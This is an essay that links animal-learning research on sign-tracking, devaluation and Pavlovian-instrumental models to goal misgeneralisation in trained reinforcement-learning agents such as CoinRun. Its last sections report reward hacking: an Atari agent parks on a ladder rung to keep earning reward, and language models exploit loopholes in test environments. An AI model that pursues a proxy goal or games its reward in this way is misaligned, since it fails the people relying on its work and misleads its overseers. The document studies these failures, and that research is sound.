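Some rats approach and gnaw a lever that signals food, which psychologists call *sign-tracking*. Others go to the food cup when the lever appears and wait there, which is *goal-tracking*. Many rats do both. Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026) note in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* that sign-trackers and goal-trackers learn the connection between lever and food equally well. Expecting food therefore can't be enough to make a rat gnaw the lever, or the goal-trackers would gnaw it too.

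The usual explanation for the difference is *incentive salience*, the attraction that a reward cue acquires in its own right. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. In the 1970s Bindra proposed that a cue for food takes on some of the motivating properties of food. In the 1980s Toates added that the cue's attraction depends on the state of the body, so a food cue attracts a hungry animal more than a full one.

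Researchers also call incentive salience "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure of the reward itself. Heck and colleagues describe mice that cannot make dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. These mice can move and climb normally but would starve surrounded by tasty food. When researchers help them to eat, they take normal amounts and prefer sugar to blander food, so they seem to like food without "wanting" it. A cue can trigger "wanting" without any deliberate choice, unlike an ordinary desire, which a person can weigh against other aims.

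### Making the food unwanted

If a cue attracts an animal because of a value stored from past rewards, the attraction should survive a change in what the reward is worth. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola tested this with 48 rats and a lever that came out for eight seconds before a drop of sugar water (*Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, 2015). After training, they let half of the rats drink sugar water in their home cages, then immediately made them ill with an injection. The other rats had the drink and the illness on separate days, so they had no reason to connect the two.

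In the test, the lever came out but no sugar water followed. The rats that had learned to avoid sugar water pressed the lever more than they had during training and tended to visit the food cup less. Almost all of this change came from the rats that had favoured the food cup most, while those that leaned more towards the lever hardly changed.

However, few of these rats were sign-trackers by the usual standard. Morrison and colleagues scored each rat from −1 (only the food cup) to +1 (only the lever) and divided the group at its median, −0.466, so many of their "sign-trackers" still preferred the cup. These rats also kept visiting the cup after the sugar water had become repellent. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the cup can itself become an attractive cue for some rats, in which case where an animal goes doesn't show why it goes there.

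Nasser, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency*, reversed the order of the experiment. They first taught 60 rats that a light came before food pellets, then made half of the rats ill after they had eaten the pellets. When the light came on again without food, they measured how long each rat kept its head in the food cup. They then trained the rats with a lever to find out which were sign-trackers. The rats that turned out to be sign-trackers had not cut back their time in the cup. This links sign-tracking to a more general inflexibility, but it doesn't show that approach to a lever resists devaluation, because the study measured visits to the cup and not approaches to a cue.

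#### Where the rat learned to avoid the food

Other experiments contradict the idea that sign-tracking ignores the food's value. Amaya, Stott and Smith (2020), in *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner*, suspected that rats might refuse a food in the cage where it had made them ill and still accept it in the test chamber. They made ten rats ill after eating pellets in the test chamber and ten after eating them somewhere else, and repeated this until every rat refused the pellets in the place where it had been ill. The rats that had been ill in the chamber then pressed the lever much less. The others pressed about as much as before, but they also ate well over half of the pellets when these were available again in the chamber, so the food there had never really lost its value for them.

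Amaya and colleagues also checked whether illness had made the rats afraid of the chamber, by making some rats ill there without giving them pellets. These rats kept pressing, so the fall in pressing depended on the link between pellets and illness. The comparison of places still has a weakness, because the rats in the chamber needed six or seven bouts of illness to refuse the pellets and the others needed only three. The extra bouts may have produced a longer-lasting aversion.

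Amaya and colleagues also describe a 2018 experiment by Derman and colleagues, in which five bouts of illness in the chamber reduced sign-tracking by about 75%. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* objects that Derman and colleagues had no goal-trackers for comparison, so their result can't show whether sign-tracking is as sensitive as goal-tracking. Duffer, Gillis and Morrison (2023) partly answer this question in *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens*. They repeatedly made rats ill after pellets in the test chamber until the rats refused every pellet. Both lever presses and cup visits then fell almost to zero.

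Where the rats were made ill probably explains much of the disagreement, but not all of the 2015 result. If their aversion had simply failed to carry over to the chamber, their visits to the cup should have stayed the same too, but these clearly fell among the strongest goal-trackers. *Increased Goal Tracking in Adolescent Rats Is Goal-Directed and Not Habit-Like* similarly reports that devaluation reduced goal-tracking but not sign-tracking in adult rats. The most likely explanation is that both behaviours depend on the food's current value, but reducing sign-tracking takes a stronger or better-placed aversion. Milder methods of devaluation may also affect sign-tracking less than illness does. One such method is satiety, which Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020) used after short and long training in *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*.

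### The Dead Sea salt experiment

Devaluation experiments test whether a cue becomes less attractive when its reward becomes worse. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes a test of whether a repellent cue would become attractive when its outcome improved. A lever came out of the wall for eight seconds, accompanied by a sound, and then a device sprayed intensely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats had never been short of salt and found the taste disgusting. They soon avoided the lever, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall.

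Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with chemicals that produce the feeling of severe salt deprivation. The next time the lever came out, without any salt water, the rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it. They had never tasted strong salt while they needed it, so they had only ever experienced it as disgusting.

A habit can't explain this, since the rats had only practised avoiding the lever. A stored value can't explain it either. If the disgusting taste counts as a reward of −1 in the simple rule for the value of the pigeon's key, training brings the lever's value close to −1. The value stays there until the rat tastes salt in its new condition and finds it good, but the rats approached the lever before that happened. Their brains must have combined what they had learned, that the lever means salt, with their present need for salt.

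*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes a model in which cue values change with bodily state in this way, and cites older experiments with a similar result. Rats drank a sour or bitter liquid mixed with salt. When researchers later deprived them of salt, the rats sought out the sour or bitter liquid, even though it no longer contained salt and they had not yet tasted salt while deprived.

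The rats' behaviour towards the lever is also hard to explain as a sensible way of getting salt. In training, a device had sprayed salt directly into their mouths wherever they stood, and gnawing the lever had never produced any. Their need for salt made the cue itself attractive, and they treated it as something to eat.

### When an animal has to learn what a reward is worth

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. Byrnes describes a series by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats could press a lever for sugar water or pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers later tested the rats when they were thirsty but no longer hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. Sugar water would now have been the better choice, but the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

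Another group had drunk sugar water while thirsty before the experiment, in sessions without the lever or chain. In the same test, these rats strongly preferred the lever. They needed *incentive learning*, which means learning from experience how much a reward is worth in a particular bodily state. Why did these rats have to taste sugar water while thirsty, when the salt-deprived rats did not need to taste salt?

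Byrnes proposes that the brain makes two kinds of prediction. One is a general estimate of how good a thought or plan is, learned from what has been good before. If a rat has never drunk sugar water while thirsty, this estimate can't reflect how good it would be. The other kind predicts specific bodily events, such as salt being about to arrive in the mouth. These predictions go to inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which respond to them according to the body's needs. In the salt experiment, the lever led to the same prediction of salt before and after the injection, but after the injection the inborn circuits responded to it positively.

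On this account, the experiments differ mainly in timing. The salt arrived just as the lever withdrew, but a rat that pressed for sugar water still had to walk to the dispenser, open a flap and drink. Byrnes suggests that predictions of bodily events fade over even a few seconds or steps, while the general estimate reaches much further ahead.

One of Balleine's early results supports this. Rats that had learned to press a lever while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but they rarely opened the flap in front of the food. The change in hunger affected flap-opening immediately, but it affected lever-pressing only after incentive learning. The smell of food near the flap could have caused the difference, although a later study designed to compare near and distant steps found the same pattern.

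Dickinson noticed something similar in himself in Sicily, where he ate watermelon one afternoon and was sick that evening after drinking too much wine. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon, and felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls.

A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas separates the effect of a situation from the effect of an action. In Byrnes's simplified description, one door in a cage led to salt water and another to plain water. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door and the other door opened by itself. For the rest, it was the other way round. When the researchers made the rats crave salt and disconnected the lever, both groups pressed it equally often, although it had given only one group access to salt. How much they pressed depended on their need for salt and on how often they had met salt water in the cage. The cage seems to have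 become a cue for salt, so that being there while needing salt made the rats more active in general. The need didn't direct them to the action that had produced salt.

Byrnes is unsure of parts of this explanation. The rats may have been slightly short of salt at times while growing up, and their ordinary feed is slightly salty, so they may have learned more about salt and their need for it than the researchers assumed. Dickinson and Balleine found that thirsty rats need no incentive learning if the sugar water is very dilute, perhaps because it tastes like the water they have always drunk when thirsty. The salt-deprived rats could have generalised from past experience in a similar way. Byrnes considers this less likely than his main explanation, but the salt experiment alone can't rule it out.

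### Whether cue-following pursues a goal

Psychologists usually call an action goal-directed if it depends both on what the action brings and on how much the animal currently wants that outcome. Omission tests the first condition and devaluation tests the second. In Manusky and colleagues' experiment, the briefly trained mice adjusted in both tests and the overtrained mice in neither. Cue-following can give a mixed result. Rats may stop approaching a lever when the food becomes repellent, or rush to it when they need salt, but they may also keep approaching a cue when doing so loses them food.

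Cue-following is therefore more flexible than a reflex. It varies with the animal's needs, and the animal can change where and how it makes contact with the cue. But the animal approaches the cue because the cue is attractive, not in order to get the food, and it can keep approaching when this brings nothing or does harm.

A trained agent that runs past the coin could resemble either the overtrained mouse or the salt-deprived rat, and a devaluation test could help to distinguish them. A CoinRun agent has no hunger, so its trainers would need a substitute, such as a screen colour that shows whether coins are currently worth anything. They would also have to test the agent with a combination of colour and object that it had never encountered in training, as the rats had never encountered salt while they needed it. An agent that ran to the right-hand end whatever the colour would resemble the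 mouse. One that ran there only when coins were valuable, and still ran past the coin, would be more like the rat at the lever.

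## How the value of a cue can outweigh the value of an action: two models with numbers

The salt-deprived rats show that a cue can attract an animal that has never gained anything by approaching it. That result doesn't explain why an animal would still approach a cue when this loses it food, or why many pigeons do so on only some trials. Two mathematical models offer an explanation. Each adds the strengths of two sources of control over the animal's behaviour, so the value of a lit key competes directly with the value of leaving it alone.

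### A bonus for pecking

Dayan and colleagues reduce the omission schedule to a single choice. When the key lights up, the bird either withholds its peck, which brings grain ($r = 1$), or pecks, which brings nothing ($r = 0$). The bird keeps three estimates, all of which start at zero. One is the value of the lit key, $v$, which changes after every trial by a fraction $\eta$ of the prediction error, as before. The other two are the value of withholding, $q_N$ (for "no-go"), and the value of pecking, $q_G$ (for "go"). They follow the same rule, but each changes only after its own action:

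$$q_N \leftarrow q_N + \eta\,(r - q_N) \quad \text{only after withholding}$$

$$q_G \leftarrow q_G + \eta\,(r - q_G) \quad \text{only after pecking}$$

The estimate $v$ is Pavlovian, because it takes no account of what the bird did. The other two are instrumental.

A *softmax* rule turns the estimates into a choice. It uses the function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, which equals one half when $x$ is zero and approaches 1 or 0 as $x$ becomes very positive or very negative. If only the instrumental values counted, the rule would be

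$$p(\text{withhold}) = \sigma\bigl(\mu\,(q_N - q_G)\bigr)$$

where $\mu$ sets how decisively the bird favours the better action. With experience $q_N$ approaches 1 and $q_G$ stays at 0, so a bird with $\mu = 5$ would withhold on $\sigma(5)$, or about 99%, of trials. This is the ordinary reinforcement learner, which leaves the key alone.

To make the bird peck, Dayan and colleagues treat pecking as the action that evolution has tied to the prediction of food, and give it a bonus that grows with $v$. The Pavlovian weight $\omega$, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of control that goes to the cue's value, and the rest goes to the learned worth of the actions. The strengths of the two actions become

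$$\text{withhold: } (1-\omega)(q_N - v) \qquad \text{peck: } (1-\omega)(q_G - v) + \omega v$$

The difference $q - v$ is the *advantage* of an action, or how much better it is than the average outcome. Only the gap between the two strengths affects the choice, so the $v$ inside the advantages cancels out. The bonus doesn't, because only pecking receives it:

$$p(\text{withhold}) = \sigma\bigl(\mu\,[(1-\omega)(q_N - q_G) - \omega v]\bigr)$$

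Once the bird has learned that withholding a peck brings food and pecking doesn't, $q_N - q_G$ is 1. The cue's pull then exceeds the learned preference when $\omega v$ is greater than $1 - \omega$. If $\omega$ is 0.8, $v$ must be above 0.25, so food has to follow the key on just over a quarter of trials. If $\omega$ is one half or less, $v$ would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible here. A fully trained bird will therefore peck on most trials only if the Pavlovian weight is well over one half.

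In the first few trials, rewarding a bird for withholding can make it more likely to peck. Suppose a bird with $\omega = 0.8$, $\mu = 5$ and a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.2 starts out equally likely to peck or withhold. If it withholds and gets grain, $v$ and $q_N$ both rise to 0.2. The expression in square brackets is then $0.2 \times 0.2 - 0.8 \times 0.2 = -0.12$, and the probability of withholding drops from 50% to 35%. If the bird pecks on the next trial and gets nothing, $v$ falls to 0.16 and the probability of withholding rises to 39%. In a bird with $\omega = 0.2$, the same first reward would have raised that probability from 50% to 65%.

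### Why pecking settles at an intermediate level

These steps form a loop. When the bird withholds pecks, it gets food, which raises the value of the key and makes the bird peck. Pecking cancels the food, so the key's value falls again and withholding becomes easier.

The level at which the loop balances follows from the equation. Since $v$ settles at the proportion of trials on which the bird withholds, and learning brings $q_N$ to 1 and leaves $q_G$ at 0, the balance point is the solution of

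$$v = \sigma\bigl(\mu\,[1 - \omega - \omega v]\bigr)$$

As $v$ rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks or stays the same, so the two sides are equal at exactly one value of $v$, which can be found by trial and error. For $\mu = 5$ and $\omega = 0.8$, the right side is 0.27 at $v = 0.5$, which is too low, and 0.45 at $v = 0.3$, which is too high. The two sides are equal at about $v = 0.38$.

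| Pavlovian weight ω | Trials with withholding, μ = 5 | Trials with withholding, μ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.2 | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 84% |
| 2/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 30% |
| 1 | 24% | 11% |

At $\omega = 2/3$, the solution is $v = 1/2$ for any $\mu$, because the expression in brackets, which $\mu$ multiplies, is then $1/3 - 1/3 = 0$. A more decisive bird, with a higher $\mu$, withholds more often if its Pavlovian weight $\omega$ is below $2/3$ and pecks more often if it is above.

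The bottom row describes a bird that ignores the effects of its pecks. With $\mu = 5$ it still does not peck on almost a quarter of trials, because its pecking cancels so much food that the light loses most of its appeal. A pigeon can therefore collect some of its grain without learning anything about the omission rule.

The pigeons described earlier fall within the range of the table. With $\mu = 5$, Schwartz's four birds, which pecked on 47% to 66% of trials, would have weights of about 0.64 to 0.85. P19, which collected over 90% of its grain, would have a weight below 0.3. A similar range may exist in people. *Action versus valence in decision making* reports that some people do substantially worse than chance when they must refrain from pressing a button to win money. In this model, a person would need a weight above two thirds to stay below chance after learning.

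Williams and Williams also saw pecking rise and fall over time. *Reframing dopamine* (Lloyd and Dayan, 2023) suggests that the slow feedback in such a loop could produce oscillations, but does not simulate them. With the values used here, the loop is too well damped for regular cycles. If chance moves $v$ away from 0.38, about 40% of the gap closes on the next trial on average, so pecking would fluctuate irregularly.

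### What the same bird should do in other experiments

Some weight will match almost any bird's pecking, so fitting a weight to each bird doesn't test the model. We learn more by keeping the weight fixed and predicting what the same bird will do under other conditions.

Schwartz and Williams's red and white keys provide one such condition. Food followed the two colours equally often, but only pecks at the red key cancelled it. Suppose the bird with $\omega = 0.8$ and $\mu = 5$ keeps separate estimates for each colour. It pecks the red key on 62% of trials, and $v$ is 0.38 for both keys. On white trials, pecking and withholding are equally good, so the bird learns no preference between them and only the cue's pull remains. The probability of pecking is then $\sigma(5 \times 0.8 \times 0.38)$, or 82%. The real birds also pecked the white key more than the red one.

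The equation also applies to Schwartz's experiment in which one colour signalled food and another a shock. Lloyd and Dayan point out that $v$ is negative when a cue predicts punishment, so the bonus becomes a penalty on acting. If a shock counts as −1 and a peck prevents it, the bird with $\omega = 0.8$ should peck the shock key on only 6% of trials, compared with 62% for the food key. The feedback loop also runs the other way, because each failure to peck brings a shock, which makes the key more frightening and pecking even less likely. A single weight can therefore produce both of the mistakes that Schwartz's pigeons made, although their lack of experience with pecking the shock colour remains a possible explanation.

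The model fails when there is no food at all. In extinction all three estimates fall to zero, and so does the expression in brackets. The model then predicts pecking on 50% of trials for every value of $\omega$ and $\mu$, whereas real pigeons eventually peck very little. Woodard and colleagues found that pigeons pecked less in extinction than under omission, but the model predicts this order only for birds with a weight above two thirds. Because the estimates also start at zero, the model predicts that untrained birds will peck at half of all lights, whereas real pigeons usually need dozens of pairings before their first peck.

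The cause is that pecking carries no penalty in the model, so the simulated bird has no reason to prefer doing nothing. Later models of people include a term that could correct this. *Obsessive-compulsive disorder is characterized by decreased Pavlovian influence on instrumental behavior* describes a task in which people decide whether to collect a shell, and its model adds a fixed bias for or against acting. If a similar term subtracts 0.6 from the strength of pecking, a pigeon with $\mu = 5$ pecks on about 5% of trials when there is no food. With $\omega = 0.8$ it pecks on 26% of trials under omission, so the order is now right. But the penalty also makes heavy pecking harder to explain, since even a bird with $\omega = 1$ would peck on only 44% of omission trials. A smaller penalty combined with a larger $\mu$ would raise that figure, but the model would then have more numbers to adjust.

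### Giving values to objects

The model is also limited because $v$ belongs to the whole situation, so it can't represent one light as more attractive than another that is on at the same time. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* avoids this problem by giving values to separate objects. Florian Lesaint, Olivier Sigaud and Mehdi Khamassi had developed its model to explain why some rats approach a lever and others the food cup, and they applied it to pigeons with few changes. Lesaint's doctoral thesis, *Modelling animal conditioning with factored representations in dual-learning* (2014), sets out the equations.

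One of the model's two systems plans. It learns which situation each action leads to and where the reward is, then looks ahead to work out the value of each action:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, $T$ is the learned probability of reaching situation $s'$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The system scores each action by its advantage $A$, which in this model is the action's value minus that of the best available action, so the best action scores 0 and the others score less.

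The other system can't look ahead. It attaches a value to each *feature*, such as the key light, the feeder or the food, and uses the same value in every situation where the feature appears. When the bird directs an action at feature $f$, the value changes by a fraction $\alpha$ of a prediction error:

$$V(f) \leftarrow V(f) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{f'} V(f') - V(f)\bigr)$$

The term with the maximum is the value of the most attractive feature in the situation that follows. Lesaint and his colleagues intend these feature values to represent incentive salience. The Pavlovian weight then combines the two systems:

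$$P(s,a) = (1-\omega)\,A(s,a) + \omega\,V(f)$$

Not pecking receives no feature value, so its strength comes only from the planning system. A softmax rule converts the strengths into probabilities, as in the other model.

#### One trial, step by step

Lesaint's simulated peckers have a weight of 0.9, a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.2. Suppose training has given the key light a value of 0.5 and the feeder a value of 0.2.

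When the key lights up, the bird can go to the key, go to the feeder or wander about. The planning system gives the feeder a slightly higher value, because a bird already waiting there can eat one step sooner. Eating is worth 1, so going to the feeder is worth 0.81 and going to the key 0.73, which makes the key's advantage −0.08. Adding the feature values gives the key a strength of $0.1 \times (-0.08) + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.44$ and the feeder a strength of $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$, so the bird will probably go to the key.

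The bird has lost nothing yet by going to the key. If it now holds back, food arrives and it walks to the feeder and eats, but if it pecks, the trial ends without food. The planning system therefore gives pecking an advantage of −0.81, but this has a weight of only 0.1. The strength of pecking is $0.1 \times (-0.81) + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.37$, against 0 for holding back. At the level of randomness that Lesaint used, the bird pecks about 92% of the time. If the weights were 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.1 and 0.9, as in his simulated non-peckers, a bird beside the key would peck about 3% of the time.

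The outcome then changes the key's value. If the bird pecks, nothing worthwhile follows, and the value drops from 0.5 to 0.4. If the bird holds back, food worth 1 appears one step later, and the value rises from 0.5 to 0.58. This model therefore has the same loop. The main difference is that the key's value stays the same when the bird goes straight to the feeder, because the bird has directed no action at the key.

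The feeder would become as attractive as the key if the model treated them the same way. Unlike the key light, the feeder is always present, and it is empty between trials. Lesaint and his colleagues assume that this lowers the feeder's value, so in the pigeon simulations they reduce that value by 30% before each new trial.

This assumption led to the prediction that with less time between trials, the food cup should lose less value and more rats should go to it. Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues (2019) confirmed in *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* that the model behaves this way, and report that an experiment by Lee and colleagues found the effect in real rats. They caution that the prediction comes entirely from the feature system. The result supports the idea that objects carry values of their own, but it isn't evidence that a planning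 system works alongside them.

#### The harmless key

The feature values also account for Williams and Williams's third experiment, in which pigeons moved their pecks to whichever key was harmless. In the simulation, the planning system does not favour either key when the bird decides where to go, because the routes to food past the two keys are equally long. The bird therefore tends to go to the key with the higher feature value, which is soon the harmless one. When the keys' roles are swapped, the preference reverses within a few trials.

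Lesaint and his colleagues argue that Dayan and colleagues' model can't reproduce these results in its current form, because it doesn't specify which of several pecks should get the bonus. An obvious extension gives the same bonus to a peck at either key. The harmless peck then has an instrumental value of 1 and the cancelling peck a value of 0. For $\omega = 0.8$ and $\mu = 5$, the bird pecks the harmless key on about 70% of trials and the cancelling key on 26%, and withholds on 4%. It loses 26% of its food instead of 62%. The third experiment is therefore compatible with both models.

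The fourth experiment distinguishes the models better. Pecking the continuously lit key was harmless, but that key did little to draw pigeons away from the cancelling key. The extended version of Dayan and colleagues' model predicts that they would switch to it, as they did to the other harmless key. In the feature model, a light that stays on between trials loses value, as the feeder does, so the cancelling key remains more attractive. This reproduces the result, but it relies on an assumption that Lesaint and his colleagues adjusted separately for the feeder and the continuously lit key.

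#### How well the model fits

Simulated pigeons with a weight of 0.9 lost almost half of the 50 rewards available in each session and did not improve. Those with a weight of 0.2 soon stopped pecking, like P19 and the birds in the 2006 study. One explanation based on these simulations is that the two studies happened to use different kinds of pigeon, in which case $\omega$ could be a lasting trait of each animal.

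Lesaint and his colleagues, however, lacked the detailed data from individual birds needed to fit the model statistically, so they tuned the parameters by hand until the simulations qualitatively matched the published curves. They also used the same simulated procedure for both studies, although the real ones differed, and gave the 2006 birds a stronger initial tendency to approach the key to represent earlier training. Because they chose a high weight for one study and a low weight for the other, the model was almost certain to reproduce the difference between them. Direct evidence would be that each bird's weight, measured in one task, predicted its pecking in another.

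The planning system is also less well supported than the feature system. Lesaint and his colleagues acknowledge that no result on negative automaintenance requires it, since a simpler system that stored the value of each action would end up with the same preferences. Pigeons can plan one or two steps ahead in mazes, but nobody has shown that they do so in front of a lit key.

### Whether the weight stays the same

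Both models keep $\omega$ fixed for each bird. Dayan and colleagues expect it to be fairly high in general, because approaching signs of food is usually useful. They also suggest that an overall control process might lower the weight when approach does harm, or that the animal might estimate it from experience.

*Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Dorfman and Gershman, 2019) develops the last idea by treating Pavlovian and instrumental learning as two rival ways of predicting reward. The Pavlovian predictor uses only the cue, while the instrumental one uses the cue and the action. The instrumental predictor can capture more, but it is more likely to fit noise when there is little data. The brain should therefore rely on the Pavlovian predictor when actions seem to make little difference, and shift towards the instrumental one as evidence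 grows that they matter.

In the experiments, people saw coloured shapes and decided whether to press a key. For one shape pressing usually won money, and for another not pressing did. For a third shape, pressing paid off 80% of the time in one condition and 50% in the other, which made the whole task seem more controllable in the first condition. When control seemed low, people had a stronger bias towards pressing, which is the human counterpart of pecking. The effect was small, but it appeared in two separate samples, of 185 and 129 people. A model with a changing weight also fitted their choices better than one with a fixed weight, and the bias faded over the session.

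If this is right, the weight should fall towards zero on an omission schedule, where food depends entirely on whether the bird pecks. Under the theory, the instrumental predictor always takes over given enough data. That fits the pigeons that nearly stopped pecking, but not those that kept pecking for over a thousand trials. Dorfman and Gershman acknowledge that their theory does not yet explain negative automaintenance. Evolution may have set a minimum for the weight, or pigeons may revise it very slowly.

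A different rule might allow pecking to last. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, model fear with a weight that rises and falls with the size of recent prediction errors. In one of their simulated mazes, where 10% of moves went astray, the weight fell with experience but levelled off at 0.42 because some prediction error always remained. If the same rule set the weight on food cues, a pigeon that pecked on some trials and not on others would keep that weight high by making its meals unpredictable.

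Dayan and colleagues also suggest why Pavlovian interference might grow with practice, as it did in the Brelands' pigs. Early in training, an animal may look ahead and notice that playing with the coin delays its food. Later, habits control its behaviour, and the pull of the coin competes on equal terms with the habits' stored values. Researchers could test this by disabling the brain regions that support habits and seeing whether the interference declines.

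### One goal and different actions

Dayan and colleagues suggest that the pecking pigeon's two systems may share one goal, grain, rather than pursuing grain and the light as separate goals, but differ in the actions they can use to get it. In their model, $v$, $q_N$ and $q_G$ all measure grain. The instrumental system can learn to favour any action that brings grain, including doing nothing. The Pavlovian system has a small, rigid set of actions, mostly approach and withdrawal, and applies them whether or not they work.

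As evidence, they note that animals will learn to press a lever just to turn on a light that has been paired with food. Both systems thus value the light. The instrumental one works to turn it on, and the Pavlovian one approaches it once it is on. Dogs that Wolfgang Köhler studied in the early twentieth century show a similar split when food is the only goal. When he released them far from a curved fence with food behind it, they ran round the fence and ate. When he released them close to it, they ran straight at the food and failed to reach it.

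Dayan and colleagues simulated an agent in a maze of 8 by 12 squares to show how far such a pull can reach. The agent knew the best route to some food just inside a fence. They then switched on a light that had been paired with food, elsewhere in the maze, and added an urge to approach it, weighted by $\omega$. With a low weight, the agent still went to the food. With a high weight, it went to the light first from almost anywhere. With an intermediate weight, it was likely to be drawn to the light if it started within a certain region around it, and this region grew with the weight. The simulation involved no learning and assumed that the agent could see the light from every square.

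The feature model blurs the distinction between a wrong goal and a wrong action, because the key light acquires its own value, which can make the bird choose it over the feeder. That value still comes from food and fades if food stops following the light. An observer who saw only the pecks could not tell whether the bird wants the light or wants grain and has a poor way of getting it.

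## Misgeneralised goals in trained agents

Researchers who study trained agents have to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, as an observer of the pecking pigeon does. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) did this for CoinRun and several similar games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. They call the reward the trainers chose the *intended objective*, and the reward the agent appears to pursue its *behavioural objective*. In goal misgeneralisation, the two objectives differ but the agent keeps its skills.

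### Lost skills and faulty rewards

An agent can also fail because its skills stop working in the new situation. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that could cross a landscape full of obstacles but got stuck when they turned its view upside down. They reserve the term *goal misgeneralisation* for agents that still have the skills to achieve the intended goal, perhaps after a little further tuning. Their definition doesn't require the agent to want anything, or to contain a representation of its goal.

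A badly specified reward causes a different problem, in which the agent does something unwanted and scores well for it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. Its learned reward function rewarded promising positions as well as real progress, so the agent went to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there indefinitely. It looked like an animal lingering at a sign of food, but the agent kept earning reward by staying there. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* also describes cases of faulty reward, in which language models learned to exploit loopholes in four test environments.

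In CoinRun the reward was correct. The agent received it if and only if it collected the coin, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. When the agent ran past the coin, it did badly even by its trainers' measure. The two problems can also occur together, if trainers specify a goal imperfectly and the agent then misgeneralises it.

### Telling a goal from a routine

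To make their definition precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. It may be an "agent" in a strict sense, which has some goal $R$ and heads for it. Or it may be a "device" $d$, which follows a fixed rule that links each observation to an action. Each explanation covers many possible goals or devices, so they average over them:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

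The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each goal or device is beforehand. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over the paths it takes there, $p_{\text{agt}}$ is greater than $p_{\text{dev}}$.

They checked this definition in a 20-by-20 grid of squares. They constructed four kinds of path whose correct classification they already knew, instead of training an agent. The possible goals were the squares an agent could reach. The possible devices were rules that determined each move by the type of square directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty square. In the table, a smaller number means a better explanation, and the last column gives the resulting probability that the path had a goal.

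| Constructed behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the target, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the target's old position after the target has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Starts in a new place and moves at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

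The test clearly separates the second row, which represents goal misgeneralisation, from the third, which represents a loss of skill. But these paths were easy cases, and the result depends on which goals and devices the researchers include. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a sensible list of goals is hard to write and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. For their trained agents, they instead proposed a plausible goal and compared the agents' behaviour with it.

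The test is also weaker than psychologists' standard for goal-directed action because it doesn't check whether the behaviour would change if the outcome lost its value. An animal that walked to a lever from any starting point purely out of habit would probably pass the test.

### The coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. Its only reward was 10 for getting the coin. The levels varied enough that the agent had to learn to avoid obstacles and enemies instead of memorising a route, but the coin was always beside the end wall.

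When the coin had been moved, the agent usually ran past it. An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. The real agent missed the visible coin less often than that. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten training runs, and their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not they could see the coin. The coin therefore had at most a modest influence on the agents' behaviour.

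In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. The methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked for help only after the agent had made mistakes. Seeing a coin in the wrong place apparently did little to disturb the agent's normal operation.

Such a proxy can survive training because following it loses the agent little or no reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. An agent that pursues the proxy optimally loses no reward in these levels. A few distinguishing levels may not correct the agent. If the proxy fails in 1% of levels, an agent that always follows it loses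 at most 1% of the maximum average reward, and training may never remove such a small loss. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler to detect than the true goal, or that occur more often.

In the first maze experiment, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. This preference persisted even when the cheese's position varied during training, until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

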